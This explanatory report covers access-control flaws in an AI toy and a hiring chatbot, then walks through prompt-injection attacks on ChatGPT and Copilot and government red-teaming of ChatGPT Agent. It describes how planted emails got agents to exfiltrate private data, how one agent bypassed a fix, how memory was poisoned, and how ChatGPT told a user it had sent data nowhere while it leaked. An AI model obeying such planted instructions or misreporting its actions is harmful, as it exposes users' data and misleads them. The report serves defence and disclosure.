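Even if a chatbot's answers are all safe, strangers may be able to read its conversations if its maker doesn't restrict access to them. In January 2026 two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read what small children had told a talking toy. Six months earlier, another pair had gained access to the records of people who applied for jobs at McDonald's through a hiring chatbot. Both pairs found access-control flaws in the ordinary software around the AI model, not in the model itself, and both companies fixed them within about a day.

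### The Bondu toy

Bondu makes a stuffed dinosaur, marketed for ages three to nine, that uses large language models to talk with children. A neighbour of the security researcher Joseph Thacker had ordered two AI toys from the company and asked him whether they were safe. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) writes that the product made a good first impression because it was expensive and the website had a safety section and mentioned two certifications. He then asked a friend, Joel Margolis, to look at the servers behind the parents' app.

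About half an hour in, Margolis noticed an unfamiliar address in the security settings that Bondu's site sends to every browser. It led to what looked like a login page for parents, with a "Login with Google" button. When he logged in with his own Google account, he reached the company's administration console, as did Thacker with his.

According to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026), the console contained transcripts of every conversation children had had with the toy, except those that parents or staff had deleted. Thacker puts the total at tens of thousands. A US senator's letter to the company (Hassan, 2026), citing reporting by Wired, puts it at more than 50,000. The console also showed children's names and birth dates, the names of relatives, and the goals parents had set for the child. A visitor could also restart the toys and update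 their software. A separate flaw let the researchers retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID.

Thacker and Margolis say they opened and stored only what they needed to prove the flaws, but they don't say how many transcripts that included. They reported the problem on the day they found it, Saturday 10 January 2026. (Thacker's timeline mistakenly gives the year as 2025; Hassan's letter has the correct date.) Margolis emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 pm, tried to reach the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later, and sent him the full report at 6:44. The console was offline by 6:54. Bondu fixed both flaws by the next day, after its lead engineer worked until six in the morning.

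The company also checked the console's access logs and found no outside visitors except the two researchers. It searched its other software for similar mistakes and found a few. The chief executive said Bondu had brought in a security firm and added monitoring, and Thacker reported that the company was setting up a bug bounty. By March, Bondu's security page mentioned regular penetration tests and invited researchers to report flaws, but it listed only the general support address and no bounty terms.

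It is less clear what Bondu told families. Hassan asked whether Bondu had alerted its customers, how many children the flaw affected, and how the company knew that nobody else had gained access. The March security page doesn't mention the incident.

Common Sense Media published a test of Bondu and two other AI toys on 22 January, after the repair but a week before Thacker's account. Klein (2026) reports in *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* that 27% of the toys' replies were unsuitable for children. The testers posed as children and talked to the toys, so they could not have found the console. Thacker and Margolis didn't test the replies, so a parent would want both tests.

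The company that makes another of those toys, the Miko 3 robot, had a similar problem. A letter published by Senator Blackburn's office describes recording the traffic between a Miko toy and the company's servers, and finding thousands of the toy's spoken replies to children that anyone could download. Miko took the files down after receiving the letter, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

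### The McHire hiring chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment site from Paradox.ai where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, who describe the case in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, took an interest after people complained on Reddit that Olivia was giving nonsensical answers. They applied for a job and tried prompt injection on the bot, which failed because Olivia seemed to choose from a set of prepared responses.

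They then tried the login page for restaurant owners, which had a small link for Paradox.ai's own staff. Entering 123456 as both username and password gave them administrator access to a test restaurant. The restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai staff, so this exposed nobody outside the company. They then applied for a job at the test restaurant and watched how the site fetched their application. The request included a record number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, they got another applicant's contact details.

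The server's reply also contained a token, a string of characters that would have logged them in as that applicant. According to Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025), the pair retrieved seven records, five of which contained personal details, and exposed no Social Security numbers.

Carroll and Curry wrote that the flaw exposed the data of more than 64 million applicants, a figure that evidently comes from the record number. Paradox.ai replied that the records were chats, not job applications, and that most contained no personal information, but it gave no count of its own. Someone who applied to three restaurants may also have three records. So 64 million is a reasonable figure for the accessible records, but the number of people was probably lower, perhaps much lower.

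The researchers found no address for reporting security problems, so they emailed people at random. They disclosed the flaw to both companies at 5:46 pm on 30 June 2025. The password stopped working at 7:31, and Paradox.ai confirmed the full repair at 10:18 the next evening. The company's statement says that it resolved everything "within a few hours", which could still be accurate if it finished the repair well before confirming it.

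Paradox.ai afterwards announced a bug bounty and a public security contact. It said it was in frequent communication with the affected client, but its statement doesn't mention telling the five applicants. It also admitted that its penetration tests had missed the flaw and that nobody had used the test account since 2019. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site, noted that the company had announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against two demanding security standards. Paradox.ai explained that at the time it had not held its contractors to its internal standards.

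### How a server should check a request

Suppose a teacher opens the record of pupil 4812 on a learning platform. The teacher's browser sends the server a request containing that number and a token that identifies the teacher's login. Before replying, the server should go through these steps:

1. Establish which account sent the request, using the login token and not a name or role that the browser supplies.
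2. Check that this type of account may do what the request asks, such as read a record or change a mark.
3. Check that this particular account has a right to this particular record, for example because pupil 4812 is in one of the teacher's classes.
4. Refuse unless all the checks succeed. Security engineers call this "deny by default".

Bondu's console performed only step 1. Google confirmed who the visitor was, but Bondu's server didn't check whether that person worked for Bondu. McHire failed at step 3, because the server didn't check whether the applicant had applied to the restaurant whose account was used to make the request. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint warning from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and two American agencies, calls this kind of flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which lets a user reach someone else's data by putting that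 person's identifier in a request.

Cancelling the 123456 password closed the way in that Carroll and Curry had used, but it didn't fix McHire, because any restaurant with a genuine account could still have changed the number. Such misuse is also hard to notice. StackHawk's *Broken Access Control* explains that the request usually comes from a logged-in customer, so nothing about the login looks odd.

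Developers sometimes rely on weaker protections. Some hide other pupils from the dashboard, but anyone can send a request to the server without using the dashboard. Others replace 4812 with a long random code, which prevents guessing, but codes turn up in shared links and old emails, and a former teacher may still have them. Random codes are a sensible extra as long as the server still carries out step 3.

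### Why the repair can be complete

Defences against prompt injection only lower the attacker's chances, but an access check is a fixed rule. If a pupil isn't on the teacher's class list, the server refuses access to that pupil's record, however the teacher words the request and however often they send it. One refused request therefore shows that the account can't perform that action on that record, until somebody changes the code or the permissions.

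This makes a retest simple. The tester logs in as one user, asks for another user's record and expects a refusal, then asks for a record the user is allowed to see and expects to get it. The second request matters because a server that refuses everyone would pass the first. For example, a platform with 60 actions and five types of account would need 600 requests to try every action on a permitted and a forbidden record. A computer can run them in minutes before each new release.

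It is hard to make sure that the list of actions is complete. Bondu's engineers found further flaws only because they looked beyond the two in the report. By contrast, Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI tool builds software from plain-language descriptions, left a reported flaw open on existing projects. A researcher reported in March 2026 that users with free accounts could read other people's projects, and the flaw stayed open on those existing projects for 48 more days, according to BeyondMachines' *Lovable AI Platform Exposed Thousands of Projects via BOLA Vulnerability*.

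Automatic scanners help little here. They can recognise many kinds of faulty code, but SecureFlag's *Why Broken Access Control Remains an Enterprise Risk* (2026) points out that they cannot determine which user should see which record. Unless someone has written that down, even a skilled penetration tester who sees a teacher open a record may be unable to tell whether it is a fault.

Fixing a flaw also can't recover data that someone has already copied. To find out whether anyone did, a company has to search the right logs. Paradox.ai said that only the researchers had entered the test account. But someone could have exploited the same flaw from another McHire account, so the test account's history can't rule out earlier misuse. Bondu's console logs have a similar gap, since they wouldn't necessarily record someone who guessed profile IDs without opening the console.

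### The same checks on a learning platform

An AI product for exams and grading had an even simpler flaw in February 2026. Its developer had built it with Lovable, which featured it on a showcase page. Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found that the login check blocked people who had logged in and admitted those who hadn't. One request sent without logging in would have revealed the mistake. Anyone could view courses and submitted work or delete accounts, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*. The product exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, as The Next Web reported in *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Lovable said it offers a free security scan before publication and leaves it to developers to act on the results.

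A school platform needs access checks beyond a working login. The table shows how the server's checks apply to the platform described at the start of this report.

| Part of the platform | What the server should check | Request that it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Student records | The record belongs to the pupil who is logged in | A pupil changes the number to open a classmate's essay |
| Teacher dashboard | The teacher currently teaches that pupil | A teacher opens the records of last year's class |
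| Parents' accounts | The school has linked this adult to this child and hasn't withdrawn the link | A parent opens the record of another child in the class |
| Supplier's support console | The visitor is an employee who needs this record for a support request | An outsider logs in with a personal Google account |
| Tutor model | The record sent to the model belongs to the pupil in the conversation | A pupil puts another pupil's number in a chat request |

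The last row is easy to miss. Bondu's servers inserted the child's profile and earlier conversations into the instructions for the model, and Thacker and Margolis saw that the product used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. An AI tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes would work in much the same way. The software that assembles those instructions often has permission to read the whole database. If that software doesn't check who is asking, the tutor could discuss one child's special needs with another child, even if the model is working correctly.

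The school platform's access checks don't protect the copy of a record that it sends to the company running the model. The platform can only send less and agree by contract what that company may keep. The tutor needs a pupil's recent algebra mistakes but hardly ever a surname or date of birth. An outside team can check what the platform sends by creating a fictional pupil and reading the outgoing requests, if the developer gives it access to them. Access checks also can't stop hidden instructions in a web page from getting a model to pass on data it was allowed to read.

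Testers can prove most of these flaws without seeing a real child's data by using one account of their own to request the record of another they own. The *CodeAI Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers outside testing of Code.org's learning platform, requires testers to use their own accounts or get the holder's permission, and to stop and report as soon as they encounter any user data. By that standard, Carroll and Curry should have stopped after the first stranger's record instead of retrieving several. But they had no test accounts from Paradox.ai and no published rules to follow.

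### Why companies put the checks off

Companies keep leaving out these checks even though they are well understood. Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *We'll Fix It Later*, looked for an explanation in educational technology. They approached about 100 people and interviewed 12 in the United States and India, including a start-up founder, a data scientist, a teacher and two software interns. All 12 recognised that privacy mattered, and all described organisations that had postponed it. The founder recalled that security was to be "a second base layer", added once the pilot projects were running.

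Security work was postponed for several reasons. Start-ups were in a hurry to reach the market, while schools and charities had to weigh the expense against spending on teaching. Staff also relied on cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to keep data safe. Those companies can encrypt a database and guard the building it sits in, but they can't know which teachers should be allowed to see a particular pupil's record. Users complained about awkward features but rarely about privacy, which is to be expected with access-control flaws because a family has no way of noticing that a stranger could read its child's record.

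Nair and Greenstadt also examined the published policies of 48 platforms, which they chose for their prominence. Of these, 32 served American schools, universities or adult learners, 13 served India, and three were built around AI. Two people scored each platform from 0 to 2 on five dimensions, using only documents within a click or two of the homepage.

| Dimension | What earned full marks | Average score (out of 2) | Platforms with full marks (%) |
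|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Specific types of data, and a commitment to collect less | 1.81 | 79 |
| Sharing with third parties | Names of the companies that receive data | 1.46 | 44 |
| Children and consent | The law, the platform's practice and a section on children | 1.05 | 38 |
| AI and automated decisions | AI named, with details of training or decisions | 0.90 | 23 |
| Accountability and breaches | A named contact, a timeline and a security standard | 1.07 | 19 |

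A third of the platforms had visible AI features but no meaningful disclosure about AI. American school platforms did better than the others on children's consent, which federal law covers directly, but not on AI or accountability. The scores fit Nair and Greenstadt's conclusion that companies improve where a rule is specific and enforceable, but the platforms also differ in other ways.

The study didn't test any platform's security, and a policy is weak evidence of what a server does. Bondu's website, for example, promised "secure authentication", as Hassan points out in the letter. The 12 interviews can't show how common postponement is, particularly as no large commercial platform took part. But they offer a believable account of how exposures like those at Bondu and McHire could happen without anyone deciding that privacy was unimportant.

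The two cases suggest that companies may also fail to act early because later repairs can take them little engineering time. Bondu and Paradox.ai each made their repairs in about a day, although SecureFlag argues that a fix at the design stage takes hours while an incident in a live product can last for weeks. Until the repairs were made, the children and applicants carried the risk, and they had no say in it.

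Nair and Greenstadt want privacy to be a condition of release. Before students can use a feature, the person responsible for it would write a one-page summary of what it collects, who receives the data and who responds to a breach. They also advise schools to demand evidence from suppliers instead of accepting a privacy policy. To check access control, a school could ask for the latest results of the refusal tests in the platform table above. A supplier that runs those tests before each release can send the results the same day.

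## ChatGPT data leaks through hidden instructions

Access checks don't protect a private record if an AI assistant that is allowed to read it follows a stranger's instructions. In 2025 and 2026, security companies found several ways to make ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot do this. The developers fixed each one, but less than two months after one of OpenAI's fixes, the team that had reported the flaw found a way around it.

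### Three conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a simple test for whether an assistant can leak data. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the danger arises when an assistant combines:

- access to private data, such as an inbox
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written, such as incoming email or a web page
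- a way to send information out, such as opening a web address or sending a message.

A leak can happen only when the assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers and has a way to send data out. The assistant treats the attacker's text as an instruction, looks up the private data and sends it.

Opening a web page sends the page's address to the website. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these addresses. If an assistant opens an address that ends with a user's name, the site's owner can read the name in the log.

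Willison lists 14 products or features with this kind of leak between April 2023 and February 2025, including some from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out rather than by restricting what the product could read. That is the obvious choice, because an email assistant that can't read email from strangers isn't much use. But users can recreate the risk by connecting tools from different suppliers, and then no single supplier can fix it.

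### One email and a Gmail inbox

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature, in February 2025. It spends five to 30 minutes searching the web and any connected accounts, then writes a report. The security company Radware found that a single email could make Deep Research leak data from a connected Gmail account, and named the flaw ShadowLeak.

The researchers sent the email to their own inbox, which also held a message with an employee's name and address. Their email looked like a routine note about a company reorganisation, and its instructions could be hidden in tiny or white text. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's email about a new employee, the agent read both messages. It then added the employee's details to a URL on the researchers' server and opened it. The user never had to open the email, so security researchers call this a zero-click attack.

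Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes several failed attempts before the attack worked. The agent refused a plain request to send personal details to an outside address, and refused again when the email said the user wanted this. The successful email claimed that the agent was authorised, described the destination as an official company system and warned that the report would otherwise be incomplete. It also gave the agent a reason to encode the details, so the software that opened the address received only a meaningless string.

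Radware reports a 100% success rate but doesn't give the number of runs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same email and says it worked 50% of the time in testing. Radware used several variants, so the two rates may be for different versions of the email. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can send the email to a whole company and needs only one success.

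Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for developers. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published the finding on 18 September.

### Why the organisation saw nothing

When an employee's computer sends data to an unknown website, the request passes through the organisation's network, where a firewall can record or block it. But Deep Research's browser runs on OpenAI's servers. The email had already reached those servers through a connection the user had approved, and the browser sent the data straight from there to the attacker. The organisation could see an employee using ChatGPT but not the request that carried the data. The employee saw no sign of the request either.

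Many earlier leaks had gone through the user's browser. The assistant's reply would include an image with private data in its web address, and the browser would send the data when it fetched the image. Radware notes that OpenAI already limited which sites such images could come from, but it found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open directly.

This also makes it hard to know whether anyone else used the flaw. Radware's researchers said there was no evidence that anyone had, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk*, but neither Radware nor the organisations could see the relevant requests. OpenAI would have had to search its own logs, and it didn't mention a search in its statement to the press.

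Radware's advisory *ZombieAgent* (2026) recommends logging everything an agent does, especially when it reads data or contacts an outside server. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it stands to gain from the advice, but the reasoning is sound. Customers can follow the advice only if the supplier provides the logs. OpenAI gives administrators of its business and education plans some records of what connected apps do.

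### How Radware got round the first fix

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it found them, so the agent could no longer add a name to the end of one. On 26 September 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way round this rule, which it describes in *ZombieAgent*. The new email supplied a complete address for each letter and digit, and the agent spelled out the private data by opening these addresses in order, without changing any of them.

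The fix had limited what an address could contain, but the agent could still choose which address to open. If an attacker can watch *k* addresses, each visit can reveal up to log₂ *k* bits. With 37 addresses, one for each of 26 letters, ten digits and a space, each visit can reveal one character, or about 5.2 bits. With only two, a visit can still reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pupil has special needs. The first fix slowed the leak but left all three of Willison's conditions in place.

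OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. ChatGPT now refuses to open a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026). OpenAI says the index comes from software that scans the public web without seeing any user's data. A link that was already public is unlikely to contain a secret from someone's conversation. If a link isn't in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user.

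OpenAI says it didn't simply allow a list of trusted sites because many of those sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them without reading.

The second fix is much better because it restricts where the agent can go on its own. It would stop both ShadowLeak and the letter-by-letter version, provided the attacker's addresses aren't in the index. But the agent can still leak information through its choice of which public addresses to visit, so a retest should check whether an attacker can get pages into the index and see when the agent visits them.

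The index also guards only one of the routes by which data can leave ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from another security company, Check Point Research, describes a leak from the part of ChatGPT that runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from that part, but it could still look up the names of websites, and those lookups could carry data out. In the demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. The patient's name and the medical assessment reached the researchers' server, while ChatGPT told the user that it hadn't sent the data anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026.

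Radware's second report also included an attack that lasted beyond one conversation. It used ChatGPT's Memory feature, which keeps information about a user for later chats. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using a connected service and then Memory in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use Memory first and then a connected service. A file with hidden instructions could therefore add a rule to Memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email and follow its instructions before answering the user in later chats.

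The researchers also altered a medical history stored in Memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading advice. An attacker can do this kind of damage even without a way to send data out. Radware had not seen ZombieAgent in real attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *Radware Discloses ZombieAgent Technique to Compromise AI Agents* (2026).

### EchoLeak and AgentForger

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security found that an email from outside the organisation could get Copilot to retrieve other internal data and put it in a web request that the attacker could observe. Aim Security named the flaw EchoLeak, and *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the email got past several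 defences in turn, including Microsoft's filter for injected prompts and its removal of links.

Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024, in which an email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, which needed no click, this attack required the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

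Microsoft learned of EchoLeak in January 2025 and tried a first fix in April, but found further problems in May. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish the repair and published in June. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Fortune (2025) that five months was very long for such a repair. Part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

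Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 ("Critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 ("High"), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Under both ratings, an attacker could use the flaw over the network without an account or any action by the user.

The AgentForger attack, which the security company Zenity reported to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, began with an ordinary web flaw. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents let employees build an agent by describing it in a chat. Zenity Labs found that a link to the real ChatGPT website could include instructions for the agent builder, which ran them as soon as the page opened. The attack required the victim to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack.

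In Zenity's demonstration, one click was then enough for the builder to create an agent, give it the victim's existing connections and switch off the approval step for sending email. The builder also scheduled the agent to check the inbox every five minutes for new instructions from the attacker. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the agent found a database password in Slack and staff pay details in the company's files, among other things.

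Web developers call the underlying problem cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user didn't intend. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made the flaw public on 23 July and called it critical, which is Zenity's own rating. Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

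| Flaw | What the attacker sends | What the user does | How data gets out | Severity rating | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Email | Asks Deep Research about email | Web address containing the data | None from Radware | About seven weeks |
| ZombieAgent | Email or file | Asks ChatGPT about email, or shares the file | Series of ready-made addresses | None from Radware | 81 days |
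| EchoLeak | Email | Uses Copilot normally | Web request containing the data | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) | About five months |
| AgentForger | Link | Clicks the link | Email | "Critical" (Zenity) | Four days |

The repair times depended more on the flaws than on the companies. OpenAI could stop AgentForger by removing one feature of a link, while Microsoft had to repair several defences that the attacker had bypassed one after another.

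Zenity found two faults in the agent builder. It ran instructions from a link without asking, and it let those instructions switch off human approval. However, the published accounts of the fix mention only the link. If a prompt can still switch off approval, an attacker who finds another way to get text into the builder could create an agent that acts without human approval. Only a person should be able to change the approval settings.

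### Blocking words or cutting connections

Some filters try to recognise an attack from its text, but OpenAI says they don't usually catch well-developed attacks. The ShadowLeak email read like an ordinary office request, and a filter would have needed information that the company didn't have the system it mentioned. OpenAI compares detecting such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

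Training a model to resist such text helps. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, as it did in Radware's early attempts. But attackers can keep revising their wording until it works, and published defences have often failed against attackers who do this. Pascal Geenens of Radware calls guardrails "a quick fix to stop a specific attack". Willison considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. It would let through one malicious email in 20, and an attacker can easily send 20 emails.

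Other countermeasures limit the damage if the model does follow the attacker's instructions. OpenAI gives the example of an employer that caps the refunds a customer service worker can issue because it expects some customers to lie. Similarly, a company can limit which records an AI assistant can read or where it can send information.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a strict version of this. OpenAI announced it in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, for organisations, including those that use ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT for Teachers. Personal accounts began to get it in June, though OpenAI says most people don't need it. Lockdown Mode switches off Deep Research and Agent Mode, and it limits ChatGPT to reading stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to an attacker's site. This should stop both of the web-based leaks that Radware found,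 but the user loses Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited.

A school also can't assume that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't automatically disable connected apps on accounts that an organisation manages. Administrators have to choose which apps can read or write data. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anywhere that an attacker might be able to see. For example, an assistant that can post to a public class page could still leak data there.

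The table compares what each type of countermeasure leaves open and what it costs the user.

| Countermeasure | What it limits | What it leaves open | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove invisible text | Wording | Instructions in plain sight | Some formatting |
| Filter for injections | Wording | Attacks that read like normal messages | Honest messages blocked by mistake |
| Train the model to refuse | Wording | Pretexts that the model accepts | Some legitimate requests |
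| Open only known public addresses | Outgoing connections | Email, apps and other ways out | Some links need the user's approval |
| Use only stored web pages | Outgoing connections | Connected apps that can send data | Live pages and up-to-date results |
| Ask a person before sending | Outgoing connections | People who approve without reading | Work that runs unattended |
| Reduce access to records | Permissions | Records that the assistant can still read | Answers that need the other records |

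The approvals can be a nuisance because OpenAI asks users to confirm every link to a website that has opted out of its indexing. Limits on connections can also fail if the developer overlooks a type of connection, as Check Point showed with website lookups.

Limits are easier to test than wording, though. A red team can assume that the model will do whatever the attacker wants, or even use a test version that does, and check whether any private data gets out. If the data can't get out even then, the team doesn't need to search for the cleverest possible email, because the wording of the attack doesn't matter.

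### A tutor that can see class records

An AI tutor on a learning platform would meet all three of Willison's conditions if it could read uploaded work, see the whole class's records and open web links. A stranger could attack it by putting hidden instructions in a free worksheet that a pupil then uploads. Radware's attack through a shared file worked in much the same way.

A pupil could also be the attacker, and then the tutor could leak data without an internet connection. For example, a pupil could hide a request for classmates' marks in an essay. If the tutor complies, the pupil can read the marks in its reply. Blocking web addresses wouldn't prevent this.

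The platform therefore has to limit both the data the tutor can read and the connections it can make. If the server's access check gives the tutor only the current pupil's record, a hidden instruction can't make it reveal a classmate's record. The platform would still need to control outgoing connections, because a hidden instruction in a stranger's worksheet could otherwise make the tutor send the current pupil's record elsewhere.

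This limits the tutor very little. It can still use the pupil's past mistakes, and if needed, the platform can supply a summary, without names, of what the class finds difficult. Replacing live browsing with a library of approved pages would limit the tutor more, since a pupil couldn't ask about an article published that morning. That seems acceptable for a tutor that mostly explains algebra or checks essays.

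An AI assistant for teachers is harder to protect. A teacher might ask it to comment on 30 essays and compare each with the class records. An access check would allow this because the teacher has a right to see every record. But a pupil could hide an instruction in an essay that gets the assistant to include another child's special needs in the feedback, which the pupil would receive once the teacher sent it.

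Radware advises separating an agent's permission to read from its permission to act, which suggests a safer design. One model reads a single essay, with no access to other pupils' records or to the web. It returns a proposed mark and selects errors from a fixed list. Ordinary software then combines these with the class records on the teacher's dashboard. The model uses a fixed list because free-form comments could carry the hidden instructions to the next model, which might have more access. It can still write comments for the teacher, as long as the platform doesn't pass them to a model that can see the class records.

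The teacher would lose some convenience. The assistant couldn't freely search the class records while discussing an essay, and an unusual comparison might take a separate request. But the teacher could still see each pupil's progress next to the new mark.

To test either product, an outside team could give each invented pupil a distinctive false detail, such as an unusual street name. It would upload essays containing hidden instructions, then search for those details in the replies, the feedback and the platform's outgoing requests. It should then repeat the search in a new conversation, in case an instruction has reached the tutor's memory. The team would need the server logs, because ShadowLeak was not visible on the screen.

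## ChatGPT Agent tested by US and UK government teams

The companies that found ShadowLeak and EchoLeak had to work out how the products' defences behaved from the outside. In 2025 OpenAI gave two government teams much more access to a new product, ChatGPT Agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in it, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get past its safeguards against biological misuse. Both found serious weaknesses, and OpenAI reported fixing them. Nearly everything publicly known about these tests comes from OpenAI.

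### A product that could act on a user's accounts

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It combined Deep Research with Operator, an earlier product that carried out tasks in a web browser. It could also run code, read files from services such as Google Drive, and work on websites where the user had logged in.

Because the agent had so many tools at once, a successful prompt injection could do more damage than before. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the agent, gives test results for the model without its filters. In the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of tests, but it resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and pass it on, compared with 75% for a version of Operator. OpenAI added filters to the system, had the agent ask users before certain actions, and switched off ChatGPT's memory.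 Several cybersecurity organisations tested the agent for injections during development, but OpenAI published no details of their attacks, to avoid helping future attackers.

The company's other main concern was biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model, the monitor, checked those and blocked dangerous replies. Software and human reviewers also looked for users to ban.

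### Two flaws that looked useless

OpenAI gave CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, early access to the agent, which helped its testers understand how the system was built. They later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. For example, if a teacher had logged in to the school's records, the attacker might have read or changed them as that teacher.

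CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product would block any attack. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that makes an agent act for the attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The attack required expertise in both software security and machine learning. A conventional security tester could have found the software flaws but given them a low rating because the protections blocked them, while a machine-learning specialist could have hijacked the agent without knowing the flaws existed. OpenAI hasn't published the steps, but the attack also had to get past several AI-based protections, which are unfamiliar to most people who look for software flaws. CAISI's team included both kinds of specialist and used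 ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

Rating flaws separately can understate the risk they pose together. A developer that did so here would have ranked these two near the bottom of its list, and one that sent software flaws and jailbreaks to different departments might never have connected them.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 50% figure, but the exact rate matters little because an attacker could try again. It also doesn't mention a retest by CAISI after the fix or a search for earlier misuse of the flaws, and these omissions are more important.

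Still, OpenAI fixed these flaws much faster than it fixed ShadowLeak. CAISI's existing work with the company probably helped, although these flaws may also have been easier to fix.

### Four rounds on the biological safeguards

AISI began its tests in May 2025, two months before the agent's release, and continued until OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI concentrates on these because it expects someone trying to make a biological weapon would need many answers from the model over weeks or months.

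The whole product needed testing because an attacker looks for a method that makes its layers of protection fail together, and separate tests of each layer can't show whether one exists. The system card reports that the model alone gave a safe reply to 88% of the hardest prompts from expert red teamers. In separate tests, the classifier picked out 96% of conversations about biology, and the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous cases in a difficult set. If the layers failed independently, only about 2% of the hardest prompts would get past all of them, but a method that made them fail together would let more through.

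OpenAI gave AISI far more than an ordinary attacker would have:

| What AISI received | How it helped |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of the safeguards | Testers could find weaknesses before release |
| Versions of the model with some refusals removed | They could test the surrounding filters without the model's refusals getting in the way |
| Internal policy on biological misuse | They knew what the filters were supposed to block |
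| The monitor's written reasoning | They could see why an attack had failed and adjust it |
| Tests with some protections and account bans switched off | They could examine one part at a time and keep going after a failed attack |

AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on AISI's results. The first rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, AISI found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the system card, but it had not yet given AISI the updated system to test, so at launch the public had only OpenAI's statement that the patches worked.

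By August AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI used some of them to train its classifiers, and it tested its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found. Other reports led it to change how it enforced its policies. AISI also found configuration mistakes that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, which a better classifier wouldn't have prevented.

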